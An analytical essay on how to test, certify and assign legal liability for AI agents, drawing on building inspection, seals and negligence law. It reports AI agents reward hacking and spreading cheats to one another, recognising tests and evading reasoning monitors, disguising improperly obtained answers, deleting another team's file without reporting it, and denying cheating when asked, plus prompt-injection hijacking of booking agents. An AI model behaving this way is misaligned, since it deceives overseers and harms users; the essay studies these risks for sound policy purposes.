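A single total also combines results for different dangers. KPMG's tests covered invented facts, high-risk subjects, harmful content, prompt injection and other scenarios. If 900 tests were split evenly between five such groups, each would have 180. Even if an agent passed all 180 prompt injection tests, its failure rate on such attacks could plausibly be as high as one in 60.

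Testing for rare disasters takes far more runs. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes three million. Software can run and grade some kinds of test that many times, but a person can't check three million bookings. Users don't need such evidence to rely on a spending limit that the payment system enforces.

The 3/*n* calculation depends on three doubtful assumptions: that the tests are independent, that they resemble the agent's real work, and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it.

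### Tests that fail together

An auditor might reach 900 tests by writing 45 scenarios and running 20 variations of each. If an agent handles one variation well, it will probably handle the other 19 well too, so they add less information than 19 new scenarios would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so 900 tests provide about as much information as 86 independent ones. If the agent passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is then roughly one in 29, rather than one in 300.

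Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same formula to auditors. If the auditors' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors can provide more than the equivalent of two independent opinions. This is a practical problem because AI models often grade other AI models' tests. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

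The risk that a checker and an agent will both miss the same fault is greatest when they share a model. If each misses 20% of faults, both will miss 4% when their mistakes are unrelated, and 12% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. METR's investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

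Once agents are in use, one agent's failure can also spread to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. "Reward hacking" means cheating to pass an automatic check without doing the task properly. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing an AI reviewer reject another agent's cheat did not reliably stop the spread, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards.

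Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. So an auditor who tests agents one at a time could get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the same agents working as a team. The average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures would come steadily or in bursts. A thousand agents that each fail once in 300 tasks will produce errors fairly steadily if their failures are independent. If failures spread from agent to agent, there may be none for weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon, which a firm's staff would find much harder to repair.

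### Attackers adapt and wind does not

Test results are a weaker guide to how an AI agent will withstand attackers than to how a roof will withstand strong winds. Attackers, unlike wind, search for weaknesses, and they can practise their attacks on an agent before using them against anyone.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 will hijack the traveller's booking agent. An auditor who tries 900 wordings at random has a 91% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who finds one that works can put it on a thousand hotel pages, and the agent may then fail on almost every page it opens. The auditor's result was correct for wordings drawn at random, but it doesn't show how often the agent will fail when an attacker chooses the wording.

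Contests give some idea of what people can do when they adapt their attacks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people attacked AI models without knowing which ones. They made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant.

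Even a 0.3% success rate is not very reassuring. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and about 95% in a thousand. In practice they are not independent, because people differ in skill and learn from their failures. Only 1,179 of the contestants succeeded, so the average probably understates what a determined expert could achieve. An auditor should therefore hire people who adapt their attacks, and report how much effort they needed to succeed as well as what share of a fixed list of attacks worked.

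### Agents that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, unlike a beam, which carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching. The ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness.

There are signs that this ability is growing. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models it released in November, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Evidence that a model knows it is being tested often comes from what it writes while it reasons, so writing nothing about a test is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

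Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of an auditor's tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 90 of the 900 clean runs provide information about its ordinary behaviour, and the auditor doesn't know which 90. The upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from one in 300 to one in 30. If the agent recognized every test, the clean runs would set no limit on that rate.

An agent's beliefs about a test can affect its behaviour even when those beliefs are wrong. METR found that agents in the July incident expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had obtained the answer improperly. The agents worked hard to make their records look legitimate, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

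The car industry had a similar problem. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Inspectors could similarly compare an agent's test results with a sample of its real work, but they would need the deployer's cooperation and some protection for customers' private data.

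Records of real incidents can also show auditors what to test for. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involved some deception as well as going beyond the task. These cases show that such behaviour also occurs outside invented scenarios, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uneventful tasks agents completed in the same period.

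### What outside tests have found

Despite these limits, outside tests reveal large differences between models. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the average over 25 scenarios. It keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Among the 20 models it had tested by early December 2026, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

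*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of cheating from one of the scenarios. An agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A bookkeeping agent that removed an awkward invoice to make the accounts balance would be doing much the same.

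Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives figures within that range of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. A developer's name is an unreliable guide, because two Google models from November, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0% and 18.6%. A shopkeeper comparing two bookkeeping agents therefore has good reason to ask which model each one uses.

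An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A user whose work resembled that one scenario would face the higher rate. Gray Swan's test settings also differ from those of a deployer, who adds different instructions, tools and limits.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all five models it examined on cybersecurity tasks in July. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475. These figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definition of cheating were different. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the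 models did not admit to cheating when the testers asked. Reading the models' reasoning also missed some cases. The institute cautioned that cheating doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

So a tester has to examine how an agent reached its result as well as whether it passed. The US standards agency NIST (2025) encouraged evaluators to search their transcripts for cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. Efroni instead builds known opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Like the standard furnace for testing walls, this puts every model under the same conditions, and the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But it only measures how agents respond to the opportunities that somebody thought to include.

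### Should an agent need to pass before release?

Some people conclude from these difficulties that testing should look for faults but shouldn't decide whether a company may release a product. Depp, for example, wants developers to test throughout an AI system's life but opposes a general requirement for government approval. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, Depp argues that no finite set of tests can establish how a changing system will behave with every user, tool and request.

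Depp's main example is the investigation at OpenAI, where six days on site and roughly $400,000 in credits produced only preliminary and qualified answers. METR's report confirms these figures, but the investigation is weaker evidence against licensing than it first appears. The credits paid for computing to investigate one extraordinarily complex incident, in which about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The $400,000 is therefore not an estimate of what it costs to test a product. Depp acknowledges that the main model was internal and that the investigators had no direct access to it or to some of OpenAI's systems, so better access could remove some of their uncertainty.

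METR itself drew a different lesson from the episode. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the power to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR thus treats the shortcomings of the first investigation as a reason to give outsiders more power, though this isn't an argument for licensing.

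Furnace tests of walls are finite too, yet cities still refuse to let people move into buildings whose walls fail them. Depp accepts that drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it. If an imperfect test can justify a licence for a drug or a block of flats, imperfection alone can't rule out a licence for an agent. A stronger objection is that agents change after testing, so a licence could soon describe a product that no longer exists.

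Depp's argument about competition is harder to answer. Small developers can't spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue, as large ones can. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 would hardly affect OpenAI but could ruin a three-person company that makes a bookkeeping agent. Established companies might even welcome rules that keep such rivals out. Depp also expects officials to require older practices while developers are discovering better ones.

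These are good reasons to match the test to the stakes. Depp does this when contrasting a coding assistant in a disposable test environment with an agent that can access critical infrastructure. Building control is similar, since a garden shed doesn't need the inspections that a tower does. An agent that can only read a ledger might need no outside test, while one that can empty a bank account might need several.

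Finding faults protects users only if somebody has to act on them. A Virginia builder who fails an inspection must correct the work before covering it, but a developer who gets a bad test result can usually release the model anyway, and the traveller may never hear of it. Public results such as Gray Swan's help buyers who know which model they are getting, but they don't help the tenant with the sparking socket, who isn't a buyer.

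A test can justify refusing an agent much more easily than approving one. If an agent cheats on 10 of 20 varied and independent tasks, an auditor can conclude that it cheats on at least 30% of tasks of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that an agent cheats on fewer than one in 300 takes 900 clean runs. A regulator or a large customer could refuse to let the agent that failed hold payment cards until its maker had fixed the fault, without certifying that any other agent was safe. This would be cheaper than a full licence and would not require anyone to establish how the agent behaves everywhere. Somebody would still have to decide how much cheating is too much, which AIUC-1 currently leaves to the customer.

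## Certificates: what they cover, when they lapse and what they tell a user

A test result describes the agent that the auditor tested, but a user may be running a different one. The third premise of the argument for relying on an agent is that the two are the same. The misused certificate for Grenfell Tower's cladding shows what can go wrong when they differ. An agent can change overnight, whereas most buildings change slowly enough for a certificate to stay roughly accurate for years.

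### What a certificate of occupancy covers

Under the International Building Code, a certificate of occupancy identifies the building, or the part of it, that the official inspected. It also lists the edition of the code, the permitted use, the type of construction, the number of people the space is designed to hold and any special conditions. A certificate for a shop for 49 people doesn't cover a nightclub for 200 in the same room, even if the layout is unchanged. A crowd in the dark takes longer to get out, so the nightclub may need more exits and sprinklers, and the owner must get a new certificate before it opens.

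Some places require a new certificate more often. The Town of Addison requires one after any change of owner, tenant or business name. A new name doesn't affect the building's structure, but the application gives inspectors a reason to return. They check that the fire extinguishers have current tags and that somebody has tested the valves protecting the water supply within the past year. Certificates of occupancy generally have no expiry date, but some of the equipment inspected for them needs regular tests.

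An official can also issue a temporary certificate for a building that is safe to use but unfinished. Addison grants them, for example, to let a shop stock its shelves or train its staff. In New York City they usually last 90 days. The International Building Code lets an official suspend or revoke a certificate if it was issued by mistake or based on false information, or if the building violates the code.

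### Forty years after the certificate

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, opened in 1981. Part of it collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. After a federal office building in Miami collapsed in 1974, Miami-Dade County had begun requiring owners to have their buildings inspected and recertified after 40 years, and Champlain Towers South was just reaching that age.

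The residents' association had started preparing early. In October 2018 an engineer it had hired reported that failed waterproofing had caused major structural damage to the concrete below the pool deck. The following month, Surfside's building official told residents that the building was in very good shape, according to the minutes of their meeting. The association had not begun the main concrete repairs when the building fell.

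Investigators from NIST found that the pool deck had been too weak from the start. Its design did not meet the code of the time, and the builders had put some of the reinforcing steel in the wrong place. Later work added heavy planters and paving, and corrosion weakened the steel. The original approval was therefore wrong when it was given, as well as old. Forty years without a collapse did not prove the deck was strong enough, because a weak deck could stand until its small margin of safety ran out.

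Florida passed a law in 2022, amended in 2023, that requires condominium buildings of three or more storeys to be inspected when they reach 30 years and every ten years after that. Local officials can require the first inspection at 25 years, for example near salt water. An engineer or architect first does a visual inspection, and a more thorough one follows if they find substantial structural deterioration. The owners must begin any structural repairs within a year of the second report, and associations must save for future repairs.

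These inspections should catch leaks and rusting steel much earlier. They are less likely to catch a deck that was designed too weak, because an engineer looking for deterioration doesn't normally redo the original calculations. Repeating an inspection corrects an earlier mistake only if the new inspector looks for that kind of mistake. An auditor who reruns last year's tests on an agent will likewise miss whatever those tests missed.

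Software in buildings already causes a milder form of this problem. In the opinion piece *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems*, Michaels, a graduate student in security, points out that an update can change the threshold of an alarm or the speed of a smoke fan months after people have moved in. New York City doesn't require anyone to inspect such software in private buildings. Michaels proposes certifying it before occupancy and retesting it every year or two. Retesting that often may be enough for a smoke fan, but a bookkeeping agent could be running on a different model within a month.

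### A certificate for the shopkeeper's agent

A useful certificate for the shopkeeper's bookkeeping agent would describe that agent in enough detail for someone to tell when it had become a different one. The figures in this draft are invented.

| Entry | Nearest equivalent for a building | Bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Use class | Enter supplier invoices, match them to payments, correct entries from the current month |
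| Workload | Occupant load | At most 60 entries a day; a person checks every entry above €1,000 |
| Standard | Edition of the code | AIUC-1, July 2026 release, with the number of tests and failures for each hazard |
| Model | Type of construction | Exact version from the developer |
| Instructions | Approved drawings | The deployer's standing instructions of 1 December 2026 |
| Tools | Equipment | The ledger and one folder of invoices; no email or web browser |
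| Write limits | Special conditions | Cannot delete entries or change a closed month |
| Spending limit | Special conditions | Zero |
| Auditor | Building official | Name of the auditor, and who chose and paid it |
| Expiry | None, unless temporary | 90 days |
| Void if | Grounds for revocation | The model, tools or limits change without approval; the deployer gave false information or concealed a serious incident |

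The workload entry matters because most safeguards for agents eventually rely on a person to notice mistakes. Samsami argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that a rule requiring human review means little unless it states, in numbers, how much the reviewer can check compared with how much there is to review. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation, especially when checking it takes effort. A shopkeeper who can properly check 60 entries a day will probably just click "approve" if the agent produces 600.

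The certificate covers the agent in its setting, so the model's developer can't issue it alone. The developer knows the model, the accounting-software company knows the instructions and tools, and the shopkeeper decides which accounts to connect. Each can make the certificate out of date without the others noticing.

### Updates, new tools and a bank account

Suppose the developer releases a new version of the model and the accounting company switches to it. The certificate was issued for the old version, so it no longer applies. The new version may be better on average but worse at something the shopkeeper needs, such as leaving closed months unchanged.

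The company could then rerun the auditor's tests. Suppose the old version failed about once in 300 tasks. The company runs 900 tests and rejects the new version if it fails seven or more. An equally reliable version has a 97% chance of passing, and one that fails three times as often has a 21% chance. As before, this assumes that the tests are independent and that the agent doesn't recognize them. Meanwhile, the agent could have the equivalent of a temporary certificate, which lets it suggest entries for a person to make.

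Requiring a full audit after every change would discourage useful changes. If someone discovers that a phrase in an invoice can hijack an agent, the agent's maker should fix the flaw by the next morning, without hesitating for fear of losing its certificate. Building departments let owners repaint a wall without a permit but require one to remove it. A certificate for an agent could similarly list the changes its maker may make without prior approval, such as blocking a new attack or lowering a limit, and require the maker to report each one.

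The risk from small changes can still add up. A company that updates its agent every two weeks will release about six versions between AIUC-1's quarterly tests. If each version has a 2% chance of adding a serious fault, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of them does.

New tools deserve more suspicion than most updates. Suppose the company lets the agent read the shop's email so that it can collect invoices itself. The agent used to read only a folder that the shopkeeper filled, but now anyone who knows the shop's email address can send it text. If it can also send replies, it has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". This is a change of use, like turning the shop into a nightclub, so the auditor's results for the old tools are very little evidence of how the agent will handle a malicious email, even though the model is the same.

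Then the shopkeeper connects the firm's bank account. A read-only connection exposes private data but can't move money. Permission to make payments changes the worst outcome from a wrong ledger to an empty account. The developer and the accounting company may have changed nothing, so neither has a reason to call the auditor. The software should refuse the connection until an auditor has extended the certificate to cover it.

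The bank could also refuse it. Similarly, in Addison, if the gas supply to a building has been off, the gas company can't restore it until a town inspector has approved a test and sent a release. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes something comparable for agents that work inside a user's online accounts. A platform could turn away an uncertified agent but couldn't reject a certified one merely because it was software. To qualify, an agent would need explicit authorization that the user could withdraw, and would have to leave records that others could audit.

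Zhang and Xu used an economic model to compare certification with letting platforms refuse any agent and letting users admit any agent. Platforms could use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, while users may ignore risks to other people. Certification did better than both in their simulations, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from real disputes. The proposal also depends on the bank being able to tell whether the agent requesting access is the one named on the certificate.

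### Proving which agent is running

An agent's description of itself is poor evidence of what it does. Agents that work with other agents often publish an "agent card" listing their skills. *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, warns that an agent can declare one capability and use another without anything in the chain detecting the difference. Red Hat built a tool called AgentTrust that gives agents artificial tasks and compares what they do with what they declared.

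Ordinary logs have a similar weakness. Sokolov, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, explains that a digital signature on a log shows which key signed it but not what software was running, because the software that wrote the log also held the key. Sharif warns in another draft that a company selling access to a model could quietly substitute a weaker one. Sharif doesn't establish how often this happens, but the shopkeeper would have no direct way to notice it.

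A newer approach, runtime attestation, takes its evidence from the computer chip. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, took over TRACE, an open standard for runtime attestation. According to the foundation's announcement (Linux Foundation, 2026), AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and the protected-computing company OPAQUE developed it together.

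TRACE relies on fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a different code. The agent's software starts in a protected part of the computer's memory. The chip computes the software's fingerprint and signs the result with a key that the person running the agent can't copy. Anyone with this signed record can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one on the certificate.

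*TRACE v0.1* (2026), the PyPI download page for the standard's software, shows a sample record with fields for the model's version and weights, the rules in force and the tools the agent called. If the accounting company switched models or removed a spending rule, the new record should no longer match the certificate. Software could check this automatically, as web browsers do with websites' security certificates, so the shopkeeper wouldn't need to understand fingerprints.

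The model field is harder to verify than the others. The leading developers keep their weights private, so the accounting company could prove that its software requested a certain version, but not which weights produced the response. The developer would have to prove that, and until it does, users have to trust the developer for that part of the record.

Even a complete record would have limits. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, explains that TRACE can't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or legal. It doesn't record the model's reasoning or protect the chip against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. OPAQUE's chief executive told Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible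 to control what agents may do and prove what they did. Such proof is useful after an accident. But if a certified agent recorded a false debt because of a forged invoice, every fingerprint could still match, and the record would accurately show that the certified agent made the mistake.

Fingerprints are also too sensitive for some purposes. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes the fingerprint as completely as rewriting them. A mismatch shows that something changed, but a person or new tests must determine whether the change matters.

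According to its PyPI page, the June version of TRACE is a developer preview, and future changes could break existing software. TRACE had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that doesn't show how many agents use it, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

### Which agents need approval before use?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires approval for AI agents in general. The EU comes closer, because its AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system. This is a check that the system meets rules such as those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and security. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also be high-risk under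 Annex I.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The reasons given in its preamble are delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national assessment systems.

For most uses in Annex III, the company that makes the system carries out the assessment itself. An outside organization, called a notified body, mainly assesses some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and products that already needed outside assessment. If the same company makes such a biometric system and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission will assign the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The company still pays but doesn't choose its inspector, which is a step towards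 the system that worked in Gujarat. The regulation also lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that notified bodies can seek approval to assess.

The AI Act treats change much as building law does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, changes that the maker planned and documented at the original assessment don't count as substantial. Certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for Annex III uses and five for Annex I products, though the body can withdraw them sooner. An agent's underlying commercial model could go through many generations in four years.

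High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Old buildings get similar exemptions, which make sense when rebuilding would be expensive. With software, the exemption may give a company a reason to postpone an improvement that would bring its agent under the act.

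None of the three invented users' agents seems to need a conformity assessment. The high-risk list doesn't include booking a holiday, keeping accounts or sorting a landlord's repair requests, although it does cover AI that prioritizes calls to the emergency services. A new task could change this. For example, if the shopkeeper's bookkeeping agent began scoring employees to decide their shifts, that part of its work could become high-risk. Samsami applied the act to an imaginary construction platform with five agents and found that a single purchase produced five different legal positions. The agent that assigned workers to jobs was high-risk because it profiled individuals. The one that rated the condition of a bridge was not, because the list of critical infrastructure doesn't include bridges.

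The United States relies on voluntary tests, mostly of models. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Defense One also reports that the order forbids agencies to require licences, but according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the relevant clause provides only that the order itself creates no mandatory licence or clearance.

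The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also complained that it was unpublished and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, so developers may feel less free to decline than the word "voluntary" suggests.

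The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money. These centres could examine secret tests without publishing instructions for attackers.

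A separate government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models before release. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The evaluations can include versions of models with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps evaluators find out what a model can do.

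Such tests may prevent serious harm, but they don't give the traveller a certificate for a booking agent. A model that is too weak to break into a power company may still obey a command hidden in a hotel review.

### What a seal tells an ordinary user

Few travellers will read a certificate like the one drafted for the shopkeeper. Most will see only a badge, and may take it to mean more than it does. For years web browsers displayed a padlock to show that a website's connection was encrypted, but fraudulent sites could have one too. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood exactly what the padlock meant, and Google later replaced it in Chrome.

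A voluntary seal can be a bad sign. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites that held a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that didn't. Edelman used trustworthiness ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software had visited hundreds of thousands of sites, entered email addresses to see whether spam followed, and checked downloads for unwanted programs. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, which have more opportunity to misbehave.

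Edelman argues that TRUSTe did little to verify sites' behaviour, so its seal was easy to get and appealed most to companies that visitors had reason to doubt. The Better Business Bureau vetted applicants more carefully, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. Even the strict check in the earlier worked example could leave certified agents less safe on average than uncertified ones, since 17.4% of the agents it certified from the worse group of applicants were unsafe. If only 10% of the agents that never applied were unsafe, a user who knew nothing else would do better to choose one without a certificate.

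SiteAdvisor measured spam and harmful downloads, whereas the seal mainly concerned privacy policies, so a site could fail one test and honestly pass the other. But a visitor who saw the seal probably hoped it meant that the site wouldn't send spam. Edelman advised SiteAdvisor, and the data are now about twenty years old. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. If so, some seals had in effect expired while still on display. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

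Restaurant hygiene grades suggest that a public rating can do better. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grade cards based on their inspection scores: A for at least 90 points out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Cities in the county adopted the rules at different times, and only some required restaurants to display the cards. Jin and Leslie (2003) used these differences to estimate the cards' effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions with those elsewhere in California and estimated that the cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%.

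Later research casts doubt on the health benefit. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data and found no convincing evidence that the grade cards had reduced foodborne illness, after accounting for a salmonella outbreak that had hit southern California before the cards arrived. Illness fell as the outbreak faded, including in places without the new grades.

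Higher scores don't prove that restaurants have become safer, because inspectors can become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and that a New York restaurant's score poorly predicted its next one. An A gives a diner little help in choosing if nearly every restaurant has one, or if it could easily be a B at the next inspection. The evidence that grades change how customers and restaurants behave is therefore stronger than the evidence that grades prevent illness.

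The Los Angeles cards avoided the problem Edelman found. The county inspected every restaurant, so the bad ones couldn't escape a grade by not applying. Scores also rose in cities where displaying the card was voluntary, probably because customers could guess why a restaurant had hidden it. An agent without an AIUC-1 certificate may be unsafe, or its maker may never have applied, and the traveller can't tell which.

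A better badge for a booking agent would show when the agent was last tested and the most it can spend, and would disappear when the certificate lapsed. The traveller could then choose another agent.

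## Duty of care: who must answer when an agent does harm

Suppose the tenant reports the sparking socket on Monday, the landlord's AI agent files the message as routine, and a fire starts on Thursday. The fourth premise of the argument for reliance holds only if someone who could have prevented the fire must answer for it and can pay. Liability law decides who must answer. Courts have applied it to buildings and products for generations but have only begun to apply it to AI agents.

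### Negligence and strict liability

Most claims for accidental harm are negligence claims, which have four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be a kind the law compensates.

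A landlord who knows about dangerous wiring will usually owe the tenant a duty to deal with it. The landlord might have breached that duty if nobody had checked how the agent sorted urgent messages. Even a careless landlord could escape liability if the fire had started ten minutes after the tenant wrote, because no electrician would have arrived in time. Courts routinely compensate people for burns and burnt furniture.

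Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove a breach of duty, so the defendant must pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The claimant must still prove the loss and its cause and, if a product caused the loss, that the product was defective. A related rule, vicarious liability, makes employers pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, however carefully they chose and supervised those employees.

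### Makers, occupiers and landlords

In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a carelessly made product could usually sue only the business that sold it to them. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) changed this in New York. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Buick owed him a duty of care even though he had no contract with the company. The duty arose because a car is dangerous if carelessly made, and because Buick knew that people other than the dealer would drive its cars without testing them again.

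Buick was responsible for the finished car even though it had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. An accounting-software company that builds a bookkeeping agent on someone else's model is in much the same position.

English law places the duty of care for a building on whoever controls it. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires an occupier to take reasonable care that visitors will be reasonably safe in using the premises for the purpose of their visit. A warning sign is enough only if it lets the visitor stay reasonably safe. A building can have more than one occupier. *Wheat v. E. Lacon & Co.* (1966) concerned a guest who died after falling down the stairs of a pub. The House of Lords held that the brewery that owned the pub and the manager who lived there were both occupiers, but that neither had been careless.

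The Act is more lenient than *MacPherson* about liability for other people's work. An occupier isn't responsible for a contractor's faulty repairs if it was reasonable to hire a contractor and the occupier took reasonable steps to check that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly. If courts borrowed both rules for agents, a software company could not blame the developer of its model for faults the company should have found, while a landlord who had chosen the software carefully might have a defence. The landlord could then use a certificate as evidence of that care.

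Tenants in the United States got much of their protection from *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* (1970). The landlord of an apartment complex in Washington, D.C. sued tenants for unpaid rent, and they offered to prove about 1,500 violations of the city's housing regulations. Under the traditional rule, tenants took a property as they found it. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the rule dated from a time when people leased farmland and could repair a simple building themselves, but a city tenant can't inspect or repair the wiring and pipes of an apartment block. The court held that every lease covered by the housing regulations included a promise to meet their standards, and that landlords could not remove this promise by contract.

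That ruling depended on an existing public standard. A court that wanted to do the same for bookkeeping agents would have no such standard to read into the contract, because AIUC-1 is private and voluntary.

### When a whole industry is careless

Companies accused of negligence often argue that they did what everyone else does, a defence that *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) limits. In 1928, two tugs towing coal barges sailed into a storm off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Working radio receivers would have picked up the storm warnings, but the tugs had none. Although receivers were cheap, few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and courts ultimately decide what care requires.

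A deployer therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that most agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues had no published internal safety results. Following AIUC-1 would help a company show that it had been careful, but a court could still find that it should have done more.

Hand later expressed the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the earlier booking-agent example, a 10-euro precaution prevented 30 euros of expected loss per trip, so leaving it out would have been negligent.

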